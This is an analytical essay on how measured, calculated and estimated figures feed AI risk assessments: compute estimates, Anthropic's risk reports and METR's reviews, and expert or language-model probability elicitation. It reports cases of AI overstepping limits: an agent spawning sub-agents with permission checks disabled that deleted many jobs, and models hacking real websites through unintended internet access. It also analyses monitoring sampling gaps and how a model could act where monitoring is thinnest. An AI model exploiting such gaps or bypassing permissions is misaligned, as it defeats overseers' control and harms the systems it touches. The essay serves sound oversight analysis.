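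That is far stricter than Epoch AI's best grade, as it should be, because a developer has records of its own chips and training runs. It still leaves some doubt near the threshold. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the threshold, but a true value 30% higher would be 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above it. An outsider with a "confident" estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ could only place the true value between 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.4 × 10²⁵, which is little help in deciding whether the developer should have notified anyone. Even an exact compute figure would be only a proxy for how dangerous the model is.

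### Figures that assume the answer

When a developer discloses almost nothing about how it trained a model, Epoch AI can estimate the training compute from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve of score against compute using other models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which the curve reaches this model's score.

Suppose that, among models with known compute, those trained with 10²³ FLOP score 50% on a benchmark, those trained with 10²⁴ score 60% and those trained with 10²⁵ score 70%. A new model scores 70%, but its developer hasn't disclosed its compute, so Epoch AI enters it as 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer had found a better way to train and used only 2 × 10²⁴. The entry is five times too high, but it isn't misleading if it includes a range of a factor of 10 either way, because the true value lies between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

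If a researcher uses the database to study how compute affects benchmark scores, the new model will fall exactly on the curve, because Epoch AI used the curve to estimate its compute. The model is evidence that better training can replace compute, but it will look like further evidence that a score of 70% takes 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding twenty such models would make the relationship look more certain without adding any information about it.

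Epoch AI therefore tells researchers to exclude these figures from any analysis of compute and benchmarks, and its database has a field for the estimation method so that they can. Researchers could not identify these figures from the width of their ranges, because an estimate based on second-hand reports about hardware could have an equally wide range. That estimate would still be usable in the study, since its errors don't come from the benchmark scores.

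A defender of the GUM could point out that metrologists know how to handle correlated errors. A statistician could allow for the correlation here if the database stated how the error in each compute figure was related to the benchmark scores. But nobody could state that relationship without knowing how the compute figure was obtained, and giving a separate range for each figure doesn't show it. The label "calculated" isn't enough either. It applies equally to compute from a parameter count and compute from a benchmark curve, so the label also has to name the inputs.

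Time horizons could have the same problem. Human baselines for long tasks are expensive, and a reply in the forum discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests replacing them with calibrated AI judges of difficulty. *BRIDGE* (2026) infers how hard tasks are from which models succeed at them, uses existing human times to convert difficulty into hours, and predicts human times for new tasks without timing anyone. These predictions can fairly be tested against real human times, and they agreed well where such times were available. But a researcher couldn't use them to test whether tasks that take people longer are harder for AI, because the method assumes that they are.

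*weirdml time horizons* goes further and uses language models to predict how long people would take on every task. Its author had personal estimates for only three of the tasks, and these suggested that the models' predictions were much too high. If every prediction is too high by the same factor, the horizons are too high by that factor as well. OpenAI's internal figures also depend on estimated times. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October the company's agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks "estimated to require two to four hours of human work". Both the success rates and the task times are estimates, which a summary such as "agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks" would leave out.

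## Staff judgement in AI companies' risk reports

When a model passes most of the tasks in a test, the test no longer shows how far the model is from a dangerous level of ability, and its developer has to rely more on people's judgement. That is why Anthropic based its February 2026 rating for automated research mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. In August, Anthropic broke the risk from misaligned models (roughly, models that act in ways a reasonable person would object to) into factors and rated most of them in words. It then set the overall rating higher than it thought its arguments required.

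### The survey behind "very low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers four kinds of catastrophe. One could follow if AI models automated research so thoroughly that technology advanced faster than governments and societies could cope with. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how likely that was. The company argued that the risk was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could not yet do the job of an entry-level researcher and so was far from automating whole fields.

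Anthropic listed five sources of evidence for this. It didn't use provenance labels, but it gave enough detail for a reader to add them:

| Evidence | Result | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified | 21.24 solved on average | Measured |
| First internal set of research tasks | At or near the top score on most tasks | Measured |
| Second internal set of research tasks | 0.613, against a threshold of 0.6 | Score measured, threshold estimated |
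| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody thought the model met the threshold | Opinions measured, capability estimated |
| Pace of improvement across models | Fairly steady, with low confidence | Calculated, then judged |

In the second set of tasks, the conclusion depended on an estimated threshold as well as a measured score. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out a model as the equal of an entry-level researcher, a threshold the designer of the tasks had chosen by judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 scored just above 0.6, but the same score would have ruled it out if the threshold had been 0.65.

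Anthropic surveyed staff on whether they thought it more than 50% likely that better tools and supporting software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of them did. They thought the model couldn't manage a vague, week-long task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that the model raised productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Differences between their jobs may explain some of that spread.

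In an update to its policy page that month, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that confidently ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

### METR's objections

METR reviewed this part of the report in March and April, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It first reviewed the report as it stood, then updated its review to account for corrections that Anthropic planned to make. The updated version is *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

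The lowest answer staff could give to the crucial question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. If all 16 had thought it was 45%, Anthropic would have reported the same result. METR suggested adding an option below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

In Anthropic's defence, replacing one junior employee is much easier than automating a whole field. A model with a 45% chance of doing the first could have a very small chance of doing the second. But nobody asked the staff about automating a whole field, so the survey doesn't measure that chance.

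Five of the 16 first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The share who disagreed with the company's conclusion fell from 31% to zero. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. The procedure was still lopsided, because Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. Someone who had answered "unlikely" with a harder threshold in mind would have had no similar prompt to reconsider.

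One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it, so METR's original review faulted Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, and one did not directly answer. METR also pointed out that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model, but the report left out "modest", which made staff seem to have ruled out more than they had. METR withdrew both criticisms in the updated review because it expected Anthropic to fix the wording.

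The survey's framing could also have pushed answers downwards. Staff read in the opening line that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, the next safety level on Anthropic's scale. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor issues.

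It graded the report's reasoning separately from the information in it. These are the updated review's grades for the main steps:

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | METR's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
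| The risk of catastrophe is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |

The middle row concerns the gap between what the model can do and how much danger it poses. METR raised the possibility of a great acceleration before full automation. It also objected that Anthropic had used AI research as an early proxy for every other field without justifying the choice. METR thought the proxy was probably sound, but wanted evidence that AI would automate AI research before fields such as biology.

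Disclosure therefore did not prevent the report from concluding more than its evidence supported. Readers of the corrected report would already know that it rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees, so labelling the survey "estimated" would add nothing. The weak point is the inference from "under 50%" to "very low". A label on the input can affect that inference only if a rule limits what an author may conclude from estimated inputs, as the JORC Code does for inferred ore. More detailed records might have prevented the miscount, though, because a table of the 16 answers would have had a blank in it.

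METR agreed with the rating because of its own tests of the model and because the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. METR (2026) also relied partly on public use in a separate review of Anthropic's case on sabotage. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident without weeks of public use free of major incidents.

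Uneventful use is observational evidence, but it depends on somebody noticing and reporting any trouble, and it is available only after the developer has released the model. A company deciding whether to release its next model would have the staff survey but not the months of use.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR doubted the staff's answers were well calibrated because of a randomised trial it ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI tools, most often the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95%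 confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The tools have improved a great deal since then. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published early results in February 2026. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time among developers from the first trial (ranging from 38% less to 9% more) and an estimated 4% less among new recruits (ranging from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result ruled out a slowdown.

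METR did not trust these figures either. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. The trial therefore probably missed much of the work on which AI helped most, and METR thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger. The early slowdown is weak evidence about the effect of current tools, but it is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge that effect, even on their own work just after finishing it.

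This evidence bears only indirectly on Anthropic's survey. The developers in the first trial overrated AI. If Anthropic's staff did the same, they were too willing to see the model as a substitute for a junior colleague, and it was further from the threshold than they thought. Their productivity estimates would also be too high. The developers believed that AI had cut the time they needed to 0.80 times what it would have been without AI, but it had raised it to 1.19 times, so they were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. If the staff's median estimate of doubled productivity were too high by the same factor, the real gain would be about 34%.

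But the error may not always run in that direction. Anthropic's staff also had to predict what the model could do with tools that did not yet exist, which is harder than judging how long a finished task took. METR was especially sceptical of such predictions from people who had spent little time with a model, and not all of the staff's experience was with the final version of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Misalignment risk as a product of factors

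Anthropic took a more formal approach to misalignment in the risk report it published in August 2026. It defined the risk as the total harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour, after allowing for whatever its safeguards prevent. The report covers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control or sabotaging safety research. For these routes, Anthropic added up the risk from different kinds of misalignment, each of which has the form

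risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

"Pervasive" misalignment would show up across a wide range of situations, while "context-dependent" misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. Anthropic rated the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
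|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low (probability and harm together) | Low (probability and harm together) | Low |

Only the "high" rating rests directly on observation, since staff have seen models misbehave. The low rating for the harm from known misalignment combines observed incidents with a judgement about how much worse they could get. Anthropic published that rating before reviewing some important evidence, the transcripts of a hacking challenge run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute had run the challenge 122 times, with the models' normal safeguards removed and internet access deliberately provided. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, reports that models took action against real targets in ten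 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

Ten runs out of 122 is 8%, with a 95% range of roughly 4% to 15%. This rate was measured on one challenge and a mixture of models. It would be an estimate, and probably a poor one, of how often Mythos 5 attacks anyone in ordinary work with its safeguards on.

The ratings for unknown misalignment have to rest on inference. Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models, tests in which it tried to catch misbehaviour, and models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned, whose faults were easy to see. These observations come from other models or from test conditions, so applying them to a new model in use means reasoning by analogy. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that pervasive misalignment was very unlikely, but he thought the case about context-dependent misalignment was weak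 and rested mostly on what Anthropic's experience suggested.

#### What the monitoring can show

Anthropic has more direct measurements for the last factor. AI monitors read a sample of what its models do inside the company. Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably have to try a harmful action many times, and that the monitors would catch at least one attempt. If they read a random share s of the activity, the chance that they read at least one of n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the sampling rates in the security blogger's commentary, for ten attempts:

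| Internal activity | Share monitored | Chance of reading at least one of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning in the most common agent software | 100% | 100% |
| Potentially impactful actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% |
| Other written reasoning that involves tools | 5% | 40% |
| Other tool use through the company's programming interface | 0.2% | 2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.2% |

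On the activity sampled at 0.2%, a model would have to make 347 attempts for the monitors to have an even chance of reading at least one. The shares are known, so the right-hand column is calculated. The number of attempts is estimated, and it matters most where the sampling rate is lowest. The formula assumes that a model doesn't choose the least monitored place to act. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, they didn't name them, but this is reassuring only if the models were trying to guess correctly.

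A monitor can read an attempt at misbehaviour and still miss it. A second stage filters the monitors' alarms before staff look at about 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that this stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but that in two cases it also threw out most of the real problems. Anthropic can measure these losses by planting known examples, but only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has already thought of.

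*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Its account of the agent's aim is therefore an estimate of something it could have observed.

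Mowshowitz has another reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice trouble. In one of the company's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only in a large retrospective review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI.

#### Factors that fail together

Breaking the risk into factors makes it easier to see where the argument is weak, but it also tempts people to multiply the ratings as if they were independent. Most of Anthropic's ratings depend on one claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deceive the people and systems that oversee them. Anthropic recognises that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

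Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that there is a 5% chance that the models can deceive their overseers. If they can't, the probability of serious misalignment is 1% and safeguards miss 1% of the harm. If they can, both figures are 50%. The average probability is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or 3.45%, and the average share missed is the same. Multiplying the two averages gives 0.12%. The correct calculation multiplies within each case first:

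0.95 × (1% × 1%) + 0.05 × (50% × 50%) = 1.26%

The true figure is more than ten times the product of the averages, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely case. Anthropic's formula remains valid if each factor is estimated given the ones before it, which means using the share missed when models are misaligned. Someone rating the factors one at a time, in words, can easily forget to do this. Labels would not prevent the mistake, since every label could be correct and the product still too low.

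Mowshowitz observes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. If "low" means 10%, two low factors multiply to 1%, but if it means 1%, they multiply to 0.01%. Anthropic also rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low. A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall risk could not have been "very low" if the words mean the same thing throughout.

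Anthropic raised the overall rating from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low", so the higher rating included a margin for doubt about those arguments. This margin works like a growth allowance, but there is no history of past cases to set its size. Mowshowitz, who read the same evidence, leaned towards "medium". The ratings have no agreed meaning, so no future event could show whether Anthropic or Mowshowitz was right.

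### Two other ratings

A rating from February also turned out to be wrong. Anthropic had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", counting its models' filters among the safeguards. Those filters had not been running on its contractors' chats since May 2025, The Next Web reported. When Anthropic learned of the gap, it raised the February rating to "low".

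The February report treated it as a fact that the filters were on, but nobody had checked this for this group of users. The mistake did not come from a staff estimate. The setting that disabled the filters had also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so the absence of alarms looked reassuring. A provenance label would have helped only if someone had listed "the filters cover all traffic" as an input and asked who had observed it. A table that labels only numbers would not have included that input.

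The August report has a new test for automated research, called CoBench, in which a model has to work out the root causes of past problems that Anthropic staff have already solved. Mowshowitz gives the scores as 50.3% for Mythos 5, 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview and 62.8% for Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. As in February, Anthropic compares measured scores with a threshold set by judgement. It thinks a model able to substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

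Anthropic complicated the comparison by leaving out problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. This lowers the scores, probably most for Mythos Preview itself. The 22-point gap between Model 2 and the threshold therefore applies only to problems selected for difficulty, and it doesn't show what share of the staff's ordinary work the model still can't do.

Staff opinion still matters, and it has changed. Mowshowitz reports that many engineers now say models could replace junior employees within several months. For other fields, Anthropic relied on even fewer people. Its 10% figure for how much AI has sped up robotics research came from one interviewee.

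*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the rating for automated research is still "low", but held with less conviction than before. Anthropic's summary table in February, however, gave the rating as "very low". The confusion is understandable, because the February text called the risk "low for the time being" in one place and "very low" in another. The difference would have been hard to miss if the ratings had been given as percentages.

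### What policies and laws require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, defines one of its thresholds for automated research numerically, as AI doubling the pace of AI progress. If a normal year's progress is worth a ninefold increase in computing power, a year at double the pace would be worth an 81-fold increase, because it would contain two years' progress. But Anthropic may "observe or expect" the doubling, and must find it "plausible" that automation is a substantial cause. A company could meet this test with either a measurement or a forecast, and the policy doesn't require it to mark which it used.

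The policy does require outside reviewers to assess separately whether the information is adequate and how strong the reasoning is. METR's February case shows why this is useful, since a single grade would have hidden the difference. However, a full outside review is compulsory only if a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and its public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can also request one, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

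Neither California's SB 53 nor the safety chapter of the European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to mark each input as measured, calculated or estimated. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The Code's safety chapter requires developers who sign it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, but lets them do so in numbers, words or both. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company that reported a guess as a test result might break that rule, but one that wrote "very low" based on a small staff survey, and said so, would probably be within the exception.

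## Expert and model-generated probabilities in AI risk models

Quantitative risk models replace ratings such as "low" with probabilities and sums of money, so people who disagree can see by how much. Most of the inputs to these models are still judgements. Some come from human experts and others from language models acting as experts. A simulation then combines them into a result that looks calculated. Researchers can test such judgements on questions with known answers, but those questions seldom cover the quantities that matter most.

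### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI published a method for building these models, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. In it, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They give each factor a baseline value for a world without AI, then ask how it would change if the attackers had an AI model of a given ability. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, including a ransomware attack on a small company.

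The calculation begins with a measurement, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking exercises. The modellers use this score to identify the hardest exercise the model can solve. They rank the exercises by how long the fastest human team took, and assume that a model able to solve one exercise can also solve every easier one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the hardest exercise was Labyrinth Linguist.

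From the next step on, the figure is an estimate rather than a measurement. Experts read about the exercise and answer a question such as: if this is the hardest task a model can solve, and attackers have full access to the model, how likely are they to get malicious code running on the victim's machines? Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the range contains the true value. They answer again after a group discussion. A computer fits a probability distribution to each expert's answers, then many times over draws a random value for every factor and calculates the loss.

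| Stage | Example | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | 55% of Cybench's exercises solved | Measured |
| Hardest exercise solved | Labyrinth Linguist | Calculated, with an assumption about easier exercises |
| Risk factor | Chance that the attackers get their code running | Estimated |
| Yearly loss | Average over the random draws | Calculated, mostly from estimates |

Someone could truthfully describe the final figure as based on benchmark results, but the benchmark score only determines which of the experts' answers goes into the calculation. Any safety-case template that sorts evidence by type has the same problem. Murray and colleagues list four types that could inform a risk factor: benchmarks, attempts by specialists to provoke harmful behaviour, trials of people working with and without AI, and incident reports. In a template with only these categories, the chance of running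 malicious code would go under "benchmark", although the number came from an expert's judgement. The template would need a second entry for how the number was obtained.

The baseline values also rest on weak evidence. For the same step in the ransomware attack, the modellers estimated a 50% chance of success without AI, with a range of 20% to 90%, and warned that the source material was weak. The warning is a useful record of the estimate's quality, but the simulation carries forward only the range.

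Murray and colleagues tested their review process by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to a security expert. The expert objected to all three. For the chance of running malicious code, which the modellers had raised from 50% to 85%, the expert suggested 60%. This is mildly encouraging, but there was only one reviewer, who knew that some values might be false. The real and falsified reasons for the malicious code estimate both cited the same statistic, that 6% of one security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts. Because the statistic was used to justify both 50% and 85%, citing it does little to support either.

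Recruiting experts is also hard. Murray and colleagues approached 43 for the ransomware scenario, and nine accepted. With ten risk factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of values. One expert apparently didn't notice the baseline and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability on one factor. Experts whose answers are far from the group's have a reason to be less sure of them, and some did give wider ranges, but others hardly widened theirs.

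The model also assumes that the number of attackers is independent of their chance of success, although an easier crime should attract more criminals. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the project, one of the modellers explained that representing such links would require experts to estimate even more parameters. The method can include a leak term to account for routes to success that nobody has modelled, but the modellers set it to zero for simplicity. This repeats the mistake people made with the shortened fault trees, although the modellers did it knowingly and said so.

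Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They offer them as something specific for other experts to dispute.

### Bands instead of exact values

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to work out how likely a chain of failures is to damage a reactor core. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) modify the method for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Because AI has so little history of comparable failures, in their version assessors choose broad, order-of-magnitude bands for likelihood and severity, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice.

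Murray and colleagues describe the likelihood of a harmful scenario as the chance that a capability exists, times the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, times the chance that harm follows. If an assessor puts each of the three between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator with a limit of one in 100,000 could not tell whether the system met it. Giving a single figure from the middle of the range would only hide this uncertainty.

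The two methods also differ in what they leave out. SaferAI's modellers could have combined their types of attacker, target and attack into hundreds of scenarios, but they kept nine, favouring those with historical precedents. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors look for hazards by working through the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world. This should turn up more unfamiliar dangers, although Murray and colleagues warn that the number of scenarios could be overwhelming. A bank of past cases helps with SaferAI's method, but it can't supply the probability of something new under either method.

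Nuclear engineers faced similar objections. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the first major American study of reactor risk drew intense criticism in 1975, and the regulator partly rejected its findings four years later. But because the study made its assumptions explicit, reviewers could challenge particular data and modelling choices, which a verdict of "sufficiently improbable" would not have allowed.

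### Language models as experts

Many of these studies use some form of the Delphi procedure, in which experts give estimates separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise. One round can take weeks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing the experts with copies of a language model. They gave 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points.

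Barrett and colleagues first tried the panel on 100 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. It was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. Calibration is a limited test by itself, because if 40% of the events on a list happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without showing which events were more likely.

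They then asked the panel about eight doubts concerning a draft safety case for the claim that a model could not meaningfully help cyberattackers. The panel assigned a probability of 69% to the doubt that serious attacks may stay undisclosed, and 19% to the doubt that models scheme to get round the evaluators' fine-tuning. Over ten runs, the standard deviation for each doubt was 4 to 7 percentage points.

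This reproducibility lets an outsider run the same prompts and check that the developer did not simply pick a convenient number. But it doesn't show that 69% is right, because the panel could make the same error every time. Seven of the eight doubts received between 62% and 73%. They may all be about equally well founded, or the panel may give roughly two-thirds to any doubt that sounds plausible. Repeating the procedure can't show which explanation is correct. The procedure also encourages agreement. It stops when the copies agree, and it gives more weight to those that changed their answers least between rounds, whether or not they were right.

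#### Tests without a true value

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, accept that nobody can check such estimates directly, and look for tests that a reliable estimator would have to pass. One is accuracy on similar questions with known answers. They hid an AI agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark, showed a panel the other agents' results and asked it to predict the missing one. These are the average errors, in percentage points:

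| Benchmark | Using the other agents' average | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 12.3 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| Cybench | 20.0 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| CyberGym | 16.7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Another test is whether the estimates respond to evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz withheld the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation between predicted and actual results on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The panels had evidently been using what they knew about the agents rather than just guessing from the pattern of numbers.

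The ranges did worse than the best guesses. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. These figures don't prove overconfidence, because Lorenz and Fritz had asked for plausible ranges without specifying how likely each range should be to contain the true value. But a modeller who entered the ranges in a simulation as 90% ranges would be overconfident.

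Agreement within a panel is not a good guide to uncertainty either. In the ransomware study, which Lorenz and Fritz repeated with their own panels, different roles played by the same model gave first-round answers that differed by 2.4 points per task. After they received a summary of the group's responses, the difference fell to 0.5 points. Answers from different models playing the same role differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 points after it. Five roles played by one model are therefore much less like five independent experts than the word "panel" suggests. Disagreement between different models, before they receive each other's answers, is a better sign of uncertainty.

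Comparing model panels with human experts is informative but doesn't show which is right. In an earlier study of how much AI would help someone develop malware, two groups of human experts differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of the groups by 5.0 points, so how closely it agreed with experts depended on which group it was compared with.

In the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues found that language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their figures for quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Those differences multiply through the risk model, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the language models'. A successful test on benchmark scores, which can't go above 100%, is weak evidence of accuracy on quantities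 with no upper limit.

Some disagreements arise because respondents interpret the question differently. When Lorenz and Fritz asked their panels about ransom payments, the information sheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two and started from $165,000, but the question was about the amount paid by victims who did pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. The written reasons revealed the mistake. A provenance label would not have, because all of these answers were estimates.

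#### A best guess that rises while the average falls

SaferAI used only language models to estimate the effect of AI in eight of its nine scenarios, and one human expert checked for implausible values. The estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose Cybench score also represented the current state of AI. In two scenarios, the expected loss was lower with current AI than without it. The reasons in the model's output included the possibility that unreliable tools might hinder skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues found that the ranges partly caused the result.

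For quantities such as the number of attackers, their formula sets the average at

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 attackers, with limits of 5 and 135 because the data is poor, and an average of 30. The language model then estimates that AI would raise the number to 15, with limits of 5 and 25, which gives an average of 15. In the simulation, AI appears to halve the number of attackers, although the best guess rose by half. The average fell because the estimator's greater certainty replaced a wide, lopsided range with a narrow, symmetrical one.

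### Confidence in a safety case

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, uses probabilities to describe how far to believe an argument rather than to describe a danger. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) define confidence in a claim as the assessors' subjective probability that it is true. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound, then look for anything that would defeat it, and only then assign probabilities.

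The method separates a "measured" claim, which states what the evidence is, from a "useful" claim, which states what the evidence means for the case. Moving from one to the other usually depends on a condition, called a sideclaim:

confidence in the useful claim = P(useful claim given measured claim) × confidence in the sideclaim

In the chatbot example, the measured claim is that the filter let through 5 of 1,000 test requests. The useful claim might be that it stops at least 98% of attackers' requests, and the sideclaim might be that the test requests resemble the ones attackers send. If assessors give the first factor 95% and the sideclaim 80%, their confidence in the useful claim is 76%. Testing another 100,000 requests of the same kind could bring the first factor close to 100%, but confidence in the useful claim could not exceed 80%. To raise that limit, the developer would have to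 find out what attackers' requests look like.

This is the closest these methods come to provenance labelling, because the author must state where the measurement ends. Bloomfield and Rushby make clear that the probabilities themselves are all judgements. They acknowledge the objection that numbers convey false precision, and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious worries about the seals in cold weather but managers relied on quantitative estimates that understated the risk. In favour of numbers, they cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood the words "fair chance" differently. Numbers also make it easier to compare arguments and to find the step that most limits confidence.

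Barrett and colleagues applied an earlier version of the arithmetic to a small fragment of a safety case with seven components. They needed about 99.3% confidence in every component to reach 95% confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend that arithmetic for general use, because it gives very low figures for any long argument and takes almost no account of how the parts relate. Two different kinds of evidence for the same claim should raise confidence in it, for example, and their new method allows for this.

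For now, these probabilities are better suited to finding weak steps in a risk assessment than to deciding whether to release an AI system. A rule requiring 95% confidence would reward assessors for raising their estimates, and nobody has a record of how often AI safety claims assigned 95% confidence turned out to be true.

### Biology: an expert survey and a laboratory trial

In biology, judged effects of AI can be compared with measured ones. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, they estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put this risk at 0.3%, rising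 to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

Both figures are estimates, and events will do little to show which is more accurate. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 57 years without such an epidemic to halve the odds in favour of the higher figure.

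Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured something much narrower: whether language models help novices do practical work in a real laboratory. Models had outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks, but those benchmarks did not show whether a beginner could turn the models' advice into working experiments. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices. They registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI, and independent judges assessed the results. Help from the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks.

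A trial of this size could easily miss a modest benefit. With about 76 people in each group, if half of them complete the task, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about 16 percentage points either side of the estimate.

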